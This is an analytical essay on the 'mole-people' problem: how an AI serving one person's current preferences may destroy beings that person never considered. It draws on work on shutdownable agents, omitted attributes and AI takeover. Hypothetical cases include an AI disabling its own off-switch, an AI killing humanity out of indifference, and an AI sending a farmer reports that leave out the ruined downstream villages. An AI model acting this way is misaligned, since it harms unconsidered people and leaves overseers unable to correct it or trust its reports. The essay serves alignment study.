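# Mole-people and the problem of indifference: what a preference-respecting AI does with things nobody has considered

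## Preferences, indifference and what an optimiser does with things that carry no weight

The mole-people problem is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that does exactly what one person's current preferences require. The person wants ore from a planned mine, but a people living underground is in the way. The person has never heard of these mole-people and has no preferences about them. The AI can therefore dig the mine and destroy them without acting against any of the person's wishes.

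Most people reject the conclusion, but it is not obvious which step they should give up. Part of the difficulty is that economists, philosophers and AI researchers use "preference" and "indifference" in technical senses that differ slightly from the ordinary ones.

### Preferences, and an AI that serves them

A preference is a ranking of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, notes that the ranking can represent a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), a paper about AI systems that do not resist being switched off, defines preference by choice alone. On this definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and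 sometimes Y.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) credits the modern version to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If an action leads to each outcome *o* with probability *p(o)*, and *u(o)* is the utility of that outcome, the action's expected utility is the sum of *p(o)* × *u(o)* over all outcomes. One of the conditions is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Another is completeness: the agent must rank every pair of options, either preferring one or ranking them exactly equal.

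A preference-respecting AI chooses only by what some person or group prefers. This definition simplifies real proposals but stays close to them. Slides from a talk by Russell, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), set out three principles for safe machines: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls for technologies that respond to human values and needs "whatever they are". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who oppose the idea, call the one-person version "preference matching" and count it among the standard assumptions of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values.

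The uncertainty in Russell's second principle is about what the person prefers, but in the mole-people story the AI has already learned this correctly.

That leaves open which preferences count. Current preferences are the ones a person holds now; Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from the person's choices. Stated preferences are those the person reports when asked. Extrapolated preferences are what the person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone who has never heard of the mole-people has made no choice with them in mind and said nothing about them, so an AI that consults current, revealed or stated preferences will find nothing about them. Extrapolated preferences might contain something, but the AI would have to work out what a better-informed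 person would think.

### Indifference, preferential gaps and questions that never came up

Someone who is indifferent between two outcomes ranks them as equally good, so any small advantage elsewhere decides between them. For example, a traveller doesn't care which of two machines to use when both sell the same train ticket at the same price. If the ticket becomes ten pence cheaper at one machine, the traveller uses that one.

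Unlike someone who is indifferent, a person with a preferential gap has no ranking between two outcomes, and still has none after a small improvement to one of them. In Thornley's example, you might lack a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but consider mint choc chip better than plain mint. If you were indifferent between pistachio and mint, you would prefer mint choc chip to pistachio. But you might well still have no preference, in which case you had a preferential gap between pistachio and mint.

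This is the small-improvement test: find two options between which someone has no preference, improve one slightly, and see whether a preference appears.

No utility function of the usual kind can represent the ice-cream case. It would need *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint) and *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint choc chip), which makes the two mints equal, but it would also need *u*(mint choc chip) > *u*(mint). Thornley takes this as a fault in the representation, since people plainly do choose this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list formalisms that handle such cases better, including utilities with several components instead of one. Suppose each flavour gets a score for richness and a score for freshness: pistachio 9 and 2, mint 3 and 8, mint choc chip 4 and 8. Suppose also that a person prefers one flavour to another only if it scores at least as well on both and better on one. This person prefers mint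 choc chip to mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of the mints.

Gaps also occur in more serious choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom, and they cite experiments that found people's preferences to be incomplete. Thornley thinks gaps are undeniable on his choice-based definition, but notes that some philosophers dispute them on other definitions.

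A gap is not reliable protection. Someone with a gap between a richer mine and a people's survival would not let one more pound of profit decide the choice. But by Thornley's definition, a person who lacks a preference sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, so the mine goes ahead some of the time. Larger changes also tend to replace a gap with a preference; Thornley, for example, would stop being neutral between mint and pistachio if somebody put raisins in the mint.

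The mine's owner in the mole-people story has never thought about the mole-people, so neither state describes the owner's attitude. The owner has not judged that they count for exactly as much as the same volume of rock, or weighed them against the ore and found the two too unlike to rank. Stuart Armstrong's *Partial preferences and models* treats a human preference as a comparison inside a small mental model that leaves most of the world out. In Armstrong's examples, people deciding whether to walk or run home do not think about the GDP of Sweden or how far Voyager 2 is from Earth. If somebody mentioned the mole-people, the owner would have to form a view on the spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people generally form preferences this way, constructing them from reasons and values they already have.

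The small-improvement test fails here because it either mistakes the owner's ignorance of the mole-people for indifference or removes that ignorance. Suppose the owner is choosing between two mines, each yielding ore worth a million pounds. The second runs through the mole-people's home, but the descriptions mention only the money, so the owner has no preference. If the second mine's yield rises by one pound, the owner picks it every time, which the test counts as indifference to the mole-people. If the descriptions also mention the mole-people, the owner is no longer ignorant of them, and the answer reflects a preference that did not exist before the test.

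An AI with a utility function has a version of the same problem, because the function must assign a number to every possible future. Two futures might differ only in whether the mole-people survive. If nothing in the owner's preferences distinguishes them, it seems natural to give both the same number, but that makes the AI indifferent to whether the mole-people survive.

### Why unmentioned things end up at extremes

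People usually leave alone things they do not care about, if only from laziness. An optimiser, a system that searches for whatever option scores highest on its objective, has no such laziness, so its indifference may be harmful.

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for a discussion on Edge.org, that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

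Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports his household version. The children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the domestic robot detects the family cat. A robot that can assess nutritional value but not sentimental value would treat the cat as food. It would do so without malice, because its objective counts the cat's meat and gives no weight to keeping the cat alive.

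The word "often" matters in Russell's sentence because an optimiser has no reason to touch a variable that doesn't affect its objective, directly or indirectly. Problems arise when things inside and outside the objective draw on the same limited stock of space, money, attention or rock. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world but can tell the robot about only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. Each feature has a minimum value, and all of them share a constraint, so that at the limit one can rise only if another falls.

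Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned feature is still above its floor. It could lower that feature slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a feature that is in the objective, which would increase the score. The original state was therefore not the best available, and the robot would not have settled there. So wherever the process comes to rest, every unmentioned feature is at its floor.

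Their worked example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four values together. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't total more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1 for revenue, 5 for engagement, 5 for variety and 7 for well-being, for a total of 18. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement, because community well-being is very hard to measure. If no value can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for revenue, 7.1 for engagement and zero for variety and well-being. This raises the system's score from 6 to about 14.1 but lowers the designer's total from 18 to about 14.1. An even split would have raised the designer's total to 20.

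Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their theorem doesn't prove an overall loss, since large enough gains elsewhere can make up for driving a feature to its floor. They also prove, roughly, that if gains in some features can never make up for an unlimited loss in another, a low enough floor leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

The outcome also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that pursues a fixed but faulty objective about outcomes with one that acts in complete ignorance. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable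 agent to worse results than the ignorant one would produce, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something of value. Similarly, a clumsy mining robot might never reach the mole-people.

In all of this work, somebody minds about the thing that gets lost. The family is fond of the cat, and the website's designer wants a healthy community but has failed to put it in the objective. Marklund and colleagues also measure a catastrophe by the designer's own true preferences. In the mole-people story, no human minds the loss. Unmentioned features still sink to their floor, because the proof doesn't depend on what the human cares about, only on an objective that leaves the feature out and a resource that both sides compete for. But it is harder to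 show that the AI did something wrong. The designer who sees 18 fall to 14.1 has a complaint, while the owner of the mine, judged by current preferences, has gained some ore and lost nothing. An objection to what the AI did has to come from somewhere else, such as what the owner would have wanted on learning the facts, or the mole-people themselves.

### Two other problems that share the name

Writers on AI risk often use "indifference" for a machine whose own goals leave humanity out. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate anyone, but people occupy space and material that could become paperclips, so the argument about shared resources applies. The remedy there is to give the machine better goals, which on Russell's view means making it serve what people want. The mining AI already serves its owner's preferences faithfully. Those preferences leave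 out the mole-people, so making the AI more faithful would not stop it from digging the mine.

Armstrong proposed "utility indifference" as a technique for making an AI neutral about being switched off. Designers adjust the utility function so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the off switch, and so gains nothing by guarding the switch or pressing it. Thornley argues that without some special arrangement, an agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly neutral between an early and a late shutdown, since any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. He proposes training agents to have preferential gaps there instead, so that such an improvement doesn't create a preference. Utility indifference has a further weakness. If the switch carries no weight in the AI's calculations, the AI has no reason to keep it working. To save a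 little memory, it might delete the code that connects the switch.

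## The mole-people: how silence in a person's preferences becomes permission to destroy

The mole-people have houses, children and opinions, and their city lies across the richest part of the seam. The AI planning the mine has surveyed the ground and has two plans. The first would run the mine through the city and kill everyone in it. The second would go around the city and produce slightly less metal. The AI picks the first plan based on the owner's current preferences.

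The case for digging runs roughly like this:

1. The AI should do what the owner's current preferences require, and may do anything they do not oppose.
2. The owner prefers more metal to less.
3. The owner has no preference about the mole-people, never having thought of them.
4. So the AI may destroy the mole-people, and it should do so if that yields more metal.

Step 4 draws two conclusions, and the second is worse because it turns permission to destroy into a requirement. A builder who may knock down a wall can still leave it standing, out of kindness or for convenience. A preference-respecting AI decides only by its owner's preferences, so it must take the straight route if that yields even one more gram of metal. The mole-people would object, but under step 1 their wishes don't count.

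Treating silence as permission is usually sensible. The owner has no view on which drill goes in first or what colour the helmets are, and an AI that refused to act on anything the owner hadn't considered would never dig. If step 1 goes wrong, it is because it treats the city the same way as the colour of the helmets. Working out which outcomes a preference for more metal ranks helps show how that happens.

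### What the owner's preference ranks

In *Toy model piece #4*, a September 2019 post, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restates his original formal definition of a partial preference. The definition splits each possible world into foreground variables *y* and background variables *z*. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, *y*+ and *y*−, and the judgment that the world (*y*+, *z*) is better than the world (*y*−, *z*) for every background *z*. His example is preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, in worlds that are otherwise identical.

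Suppose the straight route yields 100 units of metal and the detour yields 99.9. Then *y*+ is 100 and *y*− is 99.9. The background, *z*, is everything the owner isn't thinking about, including the city. The owner therefore prefers 100 units to 99.9 whether the city stands in both worlds or is gone from both. But the AI has to choose between 100 units with the city gone and 99.9 units with the city standing, so *z* differs between the two options, while the definition requires it to be the same.

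There are four worlds in play, which make six pairs:

| First world | Second world | Owner's partial preference | Utility = metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, city stands | 99.9, city stands | First is better | First is better |
| 100, city gone | 99.9, city gone | First is better | First is better |
| 100, city stands | 100, city gone | No ranking | Equal |
| 99.9, city stands | 99.9, city gone | No ranking | Equal |
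| 100, city stands | 99.9, city gone | No ranking | First is better |
| 100, city gone | 99.9, city stands | No ranking | First is better |

The owner's preference settles two of the six rows, and the last row, which is the AI's actual choice, isn't one of them. The right-hand column has entries for the other four, although the owner supplied none of them. The owner never judged even the fifth row, where the first world has more metal and a living city.

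The first row also compares the detour with a world that the AI can't produce, because getting the full 100 units requires digging through the city. People can imagine the background staying fixed, but an AI acting on the world often can't keep it fixed.

"For every *z*" may well be too strong, but weakening it doesn't help the mole-people much. Armstrong himself adds that background variables are irrelevant only while they stay within a reasonable range. A person deciding whether to walk or run home can ignore the number of deaths from malaria, but not if malaria has killed 99.999% of the population. A massacre under the mine is arguably out of range too. But if the owner's preference lapses when the city is gone, the second row of the table loses its ranking and the last row still has none, which leaves the AI with fewer preferences to guide it and still no reason to go round the city.

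### Why Armstrong changed the definition

By September 2019 Armstrong had replaced this definition twice. The problem was that it compares only two fixed foreground values, while many simple preferences involve more than two. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example "the more people smile, the better the world is". This ranks worlds with ten smiles above those with nine, nine above eight, and so on, so no single pair of values captures it. The owner's preference for metal is similar, because the owner wants more metal in general and doesn't care specifically about 100 and 99.9.

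Armstrong's first replacement was a preorder, a transitive ordering that can leave some pairs unranked and let others tie. This could express the preference about smiles, but in *Toy model piece #4* he complains that it allowed too many structures. Turning a preorder into a utility function also took a complicated procedure.

The third version uses a one-to-one map that links each world to a counterpart differing in the one feature at issue, and the preference ranks one above the other. For the mine, the map links every world to the same world with a tenth of a unit less metal. Following the links produces chains. In one chain the city stands and the metal falls from 100 to 99.9, 99.8 and so on down to nothing. In another the city is gone and the metal falls in the same way. Armstrong can say unambiguously how much better one world is than another in the same chain. He considers extending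 this into a single utility function that compares worlds in different chains, but warns that it fails once several partial preferences have to be combined.

The AI is choosing between plans in different chains, so the third definition doesn't rank them, just as the first didn't. A preorder could rank the two plans, but only if the owner had already done so. Armstrong's revisions fix a defect, but they still don't protect the mole-people.

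### How a utility function fills the gap

One reason not to leave the gap alone is that the AI has to do something, and with no ranking of the two plans it might still dig through the city some of the time. Armstrong has other reasons for wanting a utility function. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he describes someone who swaps a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, and the cherry pie for a maple pie. When people's preferences don't fit a utility function, what they end up with depends on the order of the offers, and their preferences drift over time. Armstrong would rather fix a utility function at the start, which he thinks can capture almost any set of preferences, though he concedes that something may be lost in constructing it.

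In the mine, what gets lost is easy to find. Let *M* be the amount of metal, and let *C* be 1 if the city stands and 0 if it doesn't. Consider the family of utility functions

*U* = *M* + *w* × *C*

where *w* is the weight on the city, measured in units of metal. Every one of these functions agrees with the owner's partial preference. When the city stands in both worlds, *w* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a difference of 0.1 in favour of more metal. When it is gone from both, *w* doesn't appear at all. So *w* could be 50, or 0, or −3, and the owner's preference would fit equally well.

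The function *U* = *M* is the member of this family with *w* = 0. Indifference to the mole-people enters when somebody, or some procedure, chooses that zero. The owner hasn't judged that a city is worth nothing. Zero is tempting because it gives the shortest formula and nobody can write a separate term for every object the owner has never heard of, but a formula's brevity is no evidence about the owner's preferences.

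Armstrong's own procedure doesn't set the value to zero outright, but it can produce that result. It extends each partial preference beyond the situation in which the person formed it, puts the extended preferences on a common scale, weights each by how strongly the person feels it, and combines them, usually by adding. If none of the owner's extended preferences covers the mole-people, the sum has no term for them. (The next section discusses whether a general concern for people would cover them.) Armstrong recognizes this weakness. In the interview he calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and says that the first three are relatively easy to deal with. Of situations nobody has considered, he says that people "don't actually have preferences here".

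Armstrong has also proposed a different way to fill such gaps. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* discusses cases in which ideas that normally go together no longer do, such as a race bred to be willing slaves, or the animal in Douglas Adams's fiction that wants diners to eat it. His rule gives such situations an automatic penalty, so an AI following it would try not to bring them about. Other considerations can later outweigh the penalty.

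This might protect the city. The owner associates digging a mine with solid rock and nobody getting hurt, and that association no longer holds when the rock has inhabitants. But the penalty could just as easily apply to the mole-people's existence. To the owner, a world with a hidden people under it is much stranger than one without, and digging through the city makes the world more familiar. In the comments on his post, Armstrong says that we might not want to change a race of willing slaves and "could still prefer they not exist in the first place". He is talking about whether to create such beings. The mole-people already exist, so a sensible version of the rule would penalise departures from the world as it is. That version needs a starting point and a way to measure distance from it, and the owner's preferences don't provide either.

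One commenter argued that Armstrong's penalty follows from ordinary caution. An AI brings about whichever world it rates highest, so if it badly overrates a world, everybody may end up living in it. If it underrates a world, it misses an opportunity at worst. Armstrong agreed when asked about this four years later. In the mine, though, the AI underrates the world in which the city is left standing, and missing that opportunity kills everyone who lives there.

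### What it takes to save the city

With *U* = *M*, the straight route scores 100 and the detour scores 99.9, so the AI digs through the city. With a weight on the city, the straight route still scores 100, since the city is gone, and the detour scores 99.9 + *w*. The AI goes round if

99.9 + *w* > 100, which means *w* > 0.1.

The two plans tie at a weight of exactly 0.1, and any higher weight is enough to save the city. If 10,000 mole-people live there, each has to count for only a little more than a hundred-thousandth of a unit of metal.

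The threshold is whatever the AI gains by getting rid of the mole-people, so it changes when those gains change. Suppose the mole-people might sabotage a mine that passes close by, with a 1% chance of costing the owner 50 units. The expected loss of 0.5 units reduces the value of the detour to 99.4 + *w*, so the weight now has to exceed 0.6. Or suppose the city lies in the way of thirty projects, each of which would have to give up 0.1 units to avoid it. An AI that plans them together weighs the city against 3 units instead of 0.1. A cleverer AI will usually find more uses for the ground, though it may also find ways to avoid the city that give up less.

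A weight large enough to save the city as a whole may not save all of it. Divide the city into ten districts, each with a weight of 0.02, so that the total is 0.2, twice the original threshold. Going round nine of the districts costs 0.005 units each, and going round the tenth, which sits on the best ore, costs 0.055. The full detour still costs 0.1. The AI's options now look like this:

| Plan | Metal | Weight of surviving districts | Score |
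|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Round the whole city | 99.9 | 0.2 | 100.1 |
| Round nine districts, through the tenth | 99.955 | 0.18 | 100.135 |

The AI takes the third plan and kills a tenth of the population. It has made no error, because it values each district at 0.02 units of metal, and sparing the tenth would have meant giving up more than that.

### The theorem about omitted attributes

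In one respect, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that what happens to the mole-people is the general rule. But the mole-people satisfy only some of the theorem's assumptions.

The human cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective covers only *J* of them. The human's utility *U* and the robot's objective are both continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they cover. A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* (a constraint here, not the city) is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the feasible states, and maximizes its objective in the long run. Under these assumptions, the first theorem shows that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

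The second theorem is about harm to the human. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring the human's utility down to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to the paper, loosely describes the condition as the world becoming either impossible or undesirable when pushed far enough in any direction. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that arbitrarily bad results are possible only if the world can end up in arbitrarily bad states.

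The city can be added to the list of attributes. If the owner values it but forgot to mention it, both theorems can apply. In the thought experiment, the owner doesn't value it at all. The city still falls to its floor, but the second theorem no longer applies. The owner's utility stays the same however badly the city fares, so the set of acceptable states extends without limit towards worse cities and isn't compact. Under the model, the AI's objective is complete, with *J* equal to *L*, the owner loses nothing, and digging through the city counts as a success.

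The remedies in the supplement have the same limit. One is to let the human inspect the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the robot off. But the human in the model sees only the attributes on the list, and the city isn't on it. The owner sees metal piling up and has no reason to intervene. When the objective doesn't have room for every attribute, the supplement advises the human to choose those with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the extra utility from a little more of an attribute, divided by the amount of the shared resource that the increase uses up. Small changes then leave the human better off, provided the robot doesn't waste what it takes from the other attributes. The owner gets no utility from the city, so its sensitivity is zero and it would rank last.

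In the mine, including the city in the objective made no difference until its weight passed 0.1. Under other constraints, smaller weights can matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website limits the sum of the squares of its attributes to 100. Suppose the same limit applies to metal and the city alone, each ranging from 0 to 10, and the AI maximises metal plus *w* times city. The best state gives the city 10*w*/√(1 + *w*²), which is nothing when *w* = 0 and about 0.1 when *w* = 0.01. That 0.1 reduces metal by only 0.0005 units. Any positive weight therefore protects some of the city under this constraint, because the first small amount of city takes away almost no metal. But 0.1 is only one per cent of what the city could have had, and if the city started at 8, the AI would still destroy nearly all of it.

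### Whether a tiny weight would be enough

Even so, the threshold of 0.1 looks encouraging. Nobody needs to love the mole-people for the AI to go around them, and perhaps enough regard for them would arise somehow. People have already argued about whether humanity can hope for the same.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would destroy them. Living things contain energy that an AI could use, by his rough recollection about ten times as much per square metre as a day's sunlight delivers. Soares argues that if the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to collect, an indifferent AI has a reason to harvest it. A common objection is that the AI might as well leave Earth alone and mine asteroids, since the rest of the universe holds vastly more energy, but Soares replies that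 it could do both. He adds that humans might build a second superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to remove them, as in the sabotage problem from the mine but on a larger scale.

In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which he considered a minuscule loss. If the gain is that small, even a very faint preference about humans would matter more than the resources. He pointed out that most human societies would happily spend more than a trillionth of what they have (about $100 a year for the whole of humanity) on things like the welfare of people they mostly don't care about and respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He put the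 chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50%, not 99%, and thought utter indifference was one of the less likely causes.

I find Christiano's arithmetic persuasive as far as it goes, but it carries over badly to the mine.

The detour reduces the mine's yield by a thousandth, or 0.1 units. That is a million times his higher figure, so a regard for the mole-people worth a billionth of one mine's yield wouldn't come close to saving them. But if the AI runs a million mines of this size, 0.1 units is only a billionth of everything it produces. The hope of saving them therefore depends on how the AI scales its preferences. Armstrong's usual scaling gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the average outcome 0. If the best outcome contains a hundred million more units of metal than the average one, 0.1 units changes the scaled preference for metal by only a billionth,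 and a similarly faint preference for the city could outweigh it. If the preference for the city is instead worth a fixed number of units of metal, the owner's other mines make no difference and the threshold stays at 0.1 units.

Another difficulty is that the AI could give the city's survival negative weight. Christiano notes that faint preferences can go in either direction: an AI might slightly want humans to live or slightly want them to die. If the owner has spent twenty years trying to get moles out of the lawn, a procedure that extends preferences to similar cases might apply that dislike to the mole-people. The AI would then destroy the city even if going around it took no extra resources.

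A faint preference might also be for the wrong thing. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this with people who preserve the environment while redesigning it to end the suffering of wild animals. Another commenter added that concern for "something about humans" may coincide with keeping humans alive when an AI's intelligence is low, but not when it is very high. An AI with a slight taste for underground architecture could satisfy it by scanning the city before digging.

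Christiano thought conflict was the most likely reason an AI would kill people. A delay of a few days that would hardly matter to a whole society can make one side lose a war. A milder version of this can happen in mining. If a rival's AI is bidding for the same contract and 0.1 units decides the winner, the owner loses the contract by sparing the city, and a weight of 0.2 no longer changes the decision.

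### When the weight is exactly zero

Soares complained more than once in the comments that the discussion had left his subject. He had asked what a completely indifferent AI would do, and his critics kept explaining why an AI might not be completely indifferent. He is right on the narrow point. The AI spares the city when *w* is greater than what it loses by taking the detour. If it loses less, a smaller *w* is enough, but if *w* is zero, the AI digs through the city for any advantage, even a millionth of a gram. If the straight route has no advantage, the plans tie, and whether the mole-people survive depends on how the AI breaks ties.

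The source of the weight therefore matters more than its size. Christiano's reasons for expecting an AI to care a little about humans are that they created it, dealt with it, and were important actors in its world. None of these is true of the mole-people. He also expects minds to form their preferences messily, which makes some stray concern likely. This may be true of an AI that develops its own goals, but the mining AI has no goals apart from its owner's preferences, and in the thought experiment those preferences contain nothing about the city. If the AI had a stray concern of its own, it would no longer be a preference-respecting AI.

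Another commenter suggested that AIs might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, and would do the same for "octopus people". This is much closer to what the mole-people need, since it doesn't require anyone to have heard of them. Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that broad concern for strange beings is a specific value, which an AI will have only if people work out how to put it there. Either way, the protection comes from a rule in the AI and not from the owner's preferences.

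Suppose the mole-people would also trade with the owner, and the trade is worth 0.3 units of metal. The detour then brings in 100.2 units against 100, so the AI goes round even if it gives the city no weight. One of Christiano's supporters complained that Soares had left out this kind of value, along with the value of humans to science. Soares answered the argument from trade by saying that a capable enough AI takes its trading partners apart once it can turn the material into better ones. He points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Those that remain are there because some people like horses. In the mine, trade protects the city only until a machine in the same space can supply the same 0.3 units.

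The designers could try to rule out zeros by giving a small positive weight to everything the owner has never considered. Suppose they choose 0.2, well above the threshold, and the detour passes through a bat roost, a fossil bed and an underground lake that the owner has never heard of. Going round the city scores 99.9 + 0.2, or 100.1. Going through it saves the other three and scores 100 + 0.6, or 100.6, so the AI digs through the city. To get the answer most people want, the designers would have to give the mole-people a larger weight than the lake, and the owner's preferences provide no basis for doing so.

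## People one has never heard of: does a general concern already cover them?

The owner of the mine has never heard of the mole-people, but presumably doesn't want people killed. This casts doubt on the third step of the case for digging, that the owner has no preference about the mole-people. Suppose a block of flats is on fire and a neighbour hopes the fire brigade gets everybody out. The neighbour doesn't know that a lodger lives in the attic. If the brigade left the lodger to burn, it would still be acting against the neighbour's wishes, because "everybody" included the lodger. The neighbour cared about the lodger under a description, as one of the people in the building, without having thought about the lodger in particular.

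If the mole-people are people, the owner's general wish that nobody should die applies to them too, and an AI that digs through the city acts against that wish. The objection also provides a reason, based on the owner's own preferences, for the city to count for more than the bat roost or the underground lake, which a small weight on everything unconsidered could not do.

Armstrong's chains of linked worlds can express a wish of this kind. In *Toy model piece #4*, he uses them to represent a preference for more people over fewer, linking each world to the same world with one person fewer. If 10,000 mole-people count as people, 10,000 such links lead from the world with the city to the world without it, and the owner prefers the more populous world in every link. The owner's preferences therefore rank the world with the city above a world with equal metal and no city, which gives the city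 some weight even though the owner has never thought about it. But the AI's actual choice is between the city and 0.1 units of metal, so somebody still has to put the two preferences on one scale.

The concern has to be worded carefully, because wanting more people is different from wanting nobody killed. An AI acting on the first wish could kill everyone in the city and replace them by encouraging larger families on the surface. The owner more likely wants the people who already exist to go on living.

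### Valuing what one never thinks about

A person can have a preference about a city they have never thought of. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains how. Wentworth treats a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, a network of variables that influence one another. The agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility according to that model.

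Most of the variables in the agent's model are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Light reaches a person's eyes, but the person's model contains trees, cars and other people. Values depend mostly on these inferred things. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smile, since the smile might be forced. Wentworth later illustrated this with a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If you had paid to have your name on it, you would want the name to be there, even though you might never find out whether it was.

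The model also covers far more than the agent could work through. Wentworth borrows the idea of lazy evaluation from programming. A program can hold an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule that generates the entries and generating only those it needs. People seem to do something similar. They have a general idea of what villages are like, and fill in the details of a particular village only when a question depends on them.

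The same trick works for values. Let *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on be the happiness of each person in the world, and suppose the agent's utility is

*U* = *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) + *f*(*X*₃) + …

If a decision affects only *X*₃, the agent can compare just *f*(*X*₃) under each option, because every other term is the same whichever option it picks. Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never has to think about that person, since none of his actions affects them in a way he can predict.

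A general concern that already covers the mole-people explains the owner's silence better than indifference does. The owner's sum may always have included terms for them, but the owner never worked those terms out. Nothing the owner did had any effect at that depth, so the terms were the same for every option and cancelled. Once an AI starts digging there on the owner's behalf, its choices can affect the mole-people, and the terms no longer cancel. The AI will fill in the missing terms if it applies the rule behind the owner's conclusions rather than copying the conclusions, which omit them.

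The AI can't learn the rule by watching the owner, because choices reveal nothing about how much somebody values people whom those choices never affect. Wentworth points out that this holds even for a perfectly rational agent. So the owner's history doesn't settle the weight on the city, and neither did the preference for metal.

The post is named after another difficulty, which is that the latent variables belong to the person's model, and the AI has a different model, probably a better one. People's concepts feel to them like pointers to real things, and the AI has to find out which things, if any, they point to. Some point to nothing, as when somebody values the happiness of ghosts. The concept of a tree clearly does point to something, because trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien could discover that pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict the next.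 But in general, Wentworth sees the AI as stuck. If it adopts the person's model, it adopts the person's mistakes too, and if it keeps its own, the things the person values may not appear in it.

### The villages downstream

Suppose a farmer asks an AI to manage the water from a river. The farmer's utility is the value of the crop plus the welfare of everybody else. Three villages the farmer has never heard of lie eighty kilometres downstream. Each has a welfare of 20 if the river flows and 5 if it runs dry. Taking all the water produces a crop worth 60, and taking half produces one worth 50. The farmer's actual utility is therefore 60 + 15 = 75 if the AI takes all the water, and 50 + 60 = 110 if it takes half.

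The farmer can't inspect eighty kilometres of river, so the AI describes each outcome in a report and the farmer scores it. When a report leaves something out, the farmer assumes nothing unusual has happened, and so credits the people downstream with their normal 60.

| Water taken | Contents of the report | Farmer's score | Farmer's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Crop and healthy villages | 110 | 110 |
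| All | Crop and dry wells | 75 | 75 |
| All | Crop only | 120 | 75 |

An AI trained to earn high scores will take all the water and send a report about the crop, even if it has no intention to deceive. Training favours whatever scores best, and ruining the village doesn't lower the AI's score if the farmer never hears about it. The farmer does care about the villagers, but the training has taught the AI to serve the farmer's estimate of how they are doing.

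In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Mass graves appear mainly in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. In other worlds the killing goes on but doesn't appear in the pictures, and the person ranks them no lower for it, so the AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

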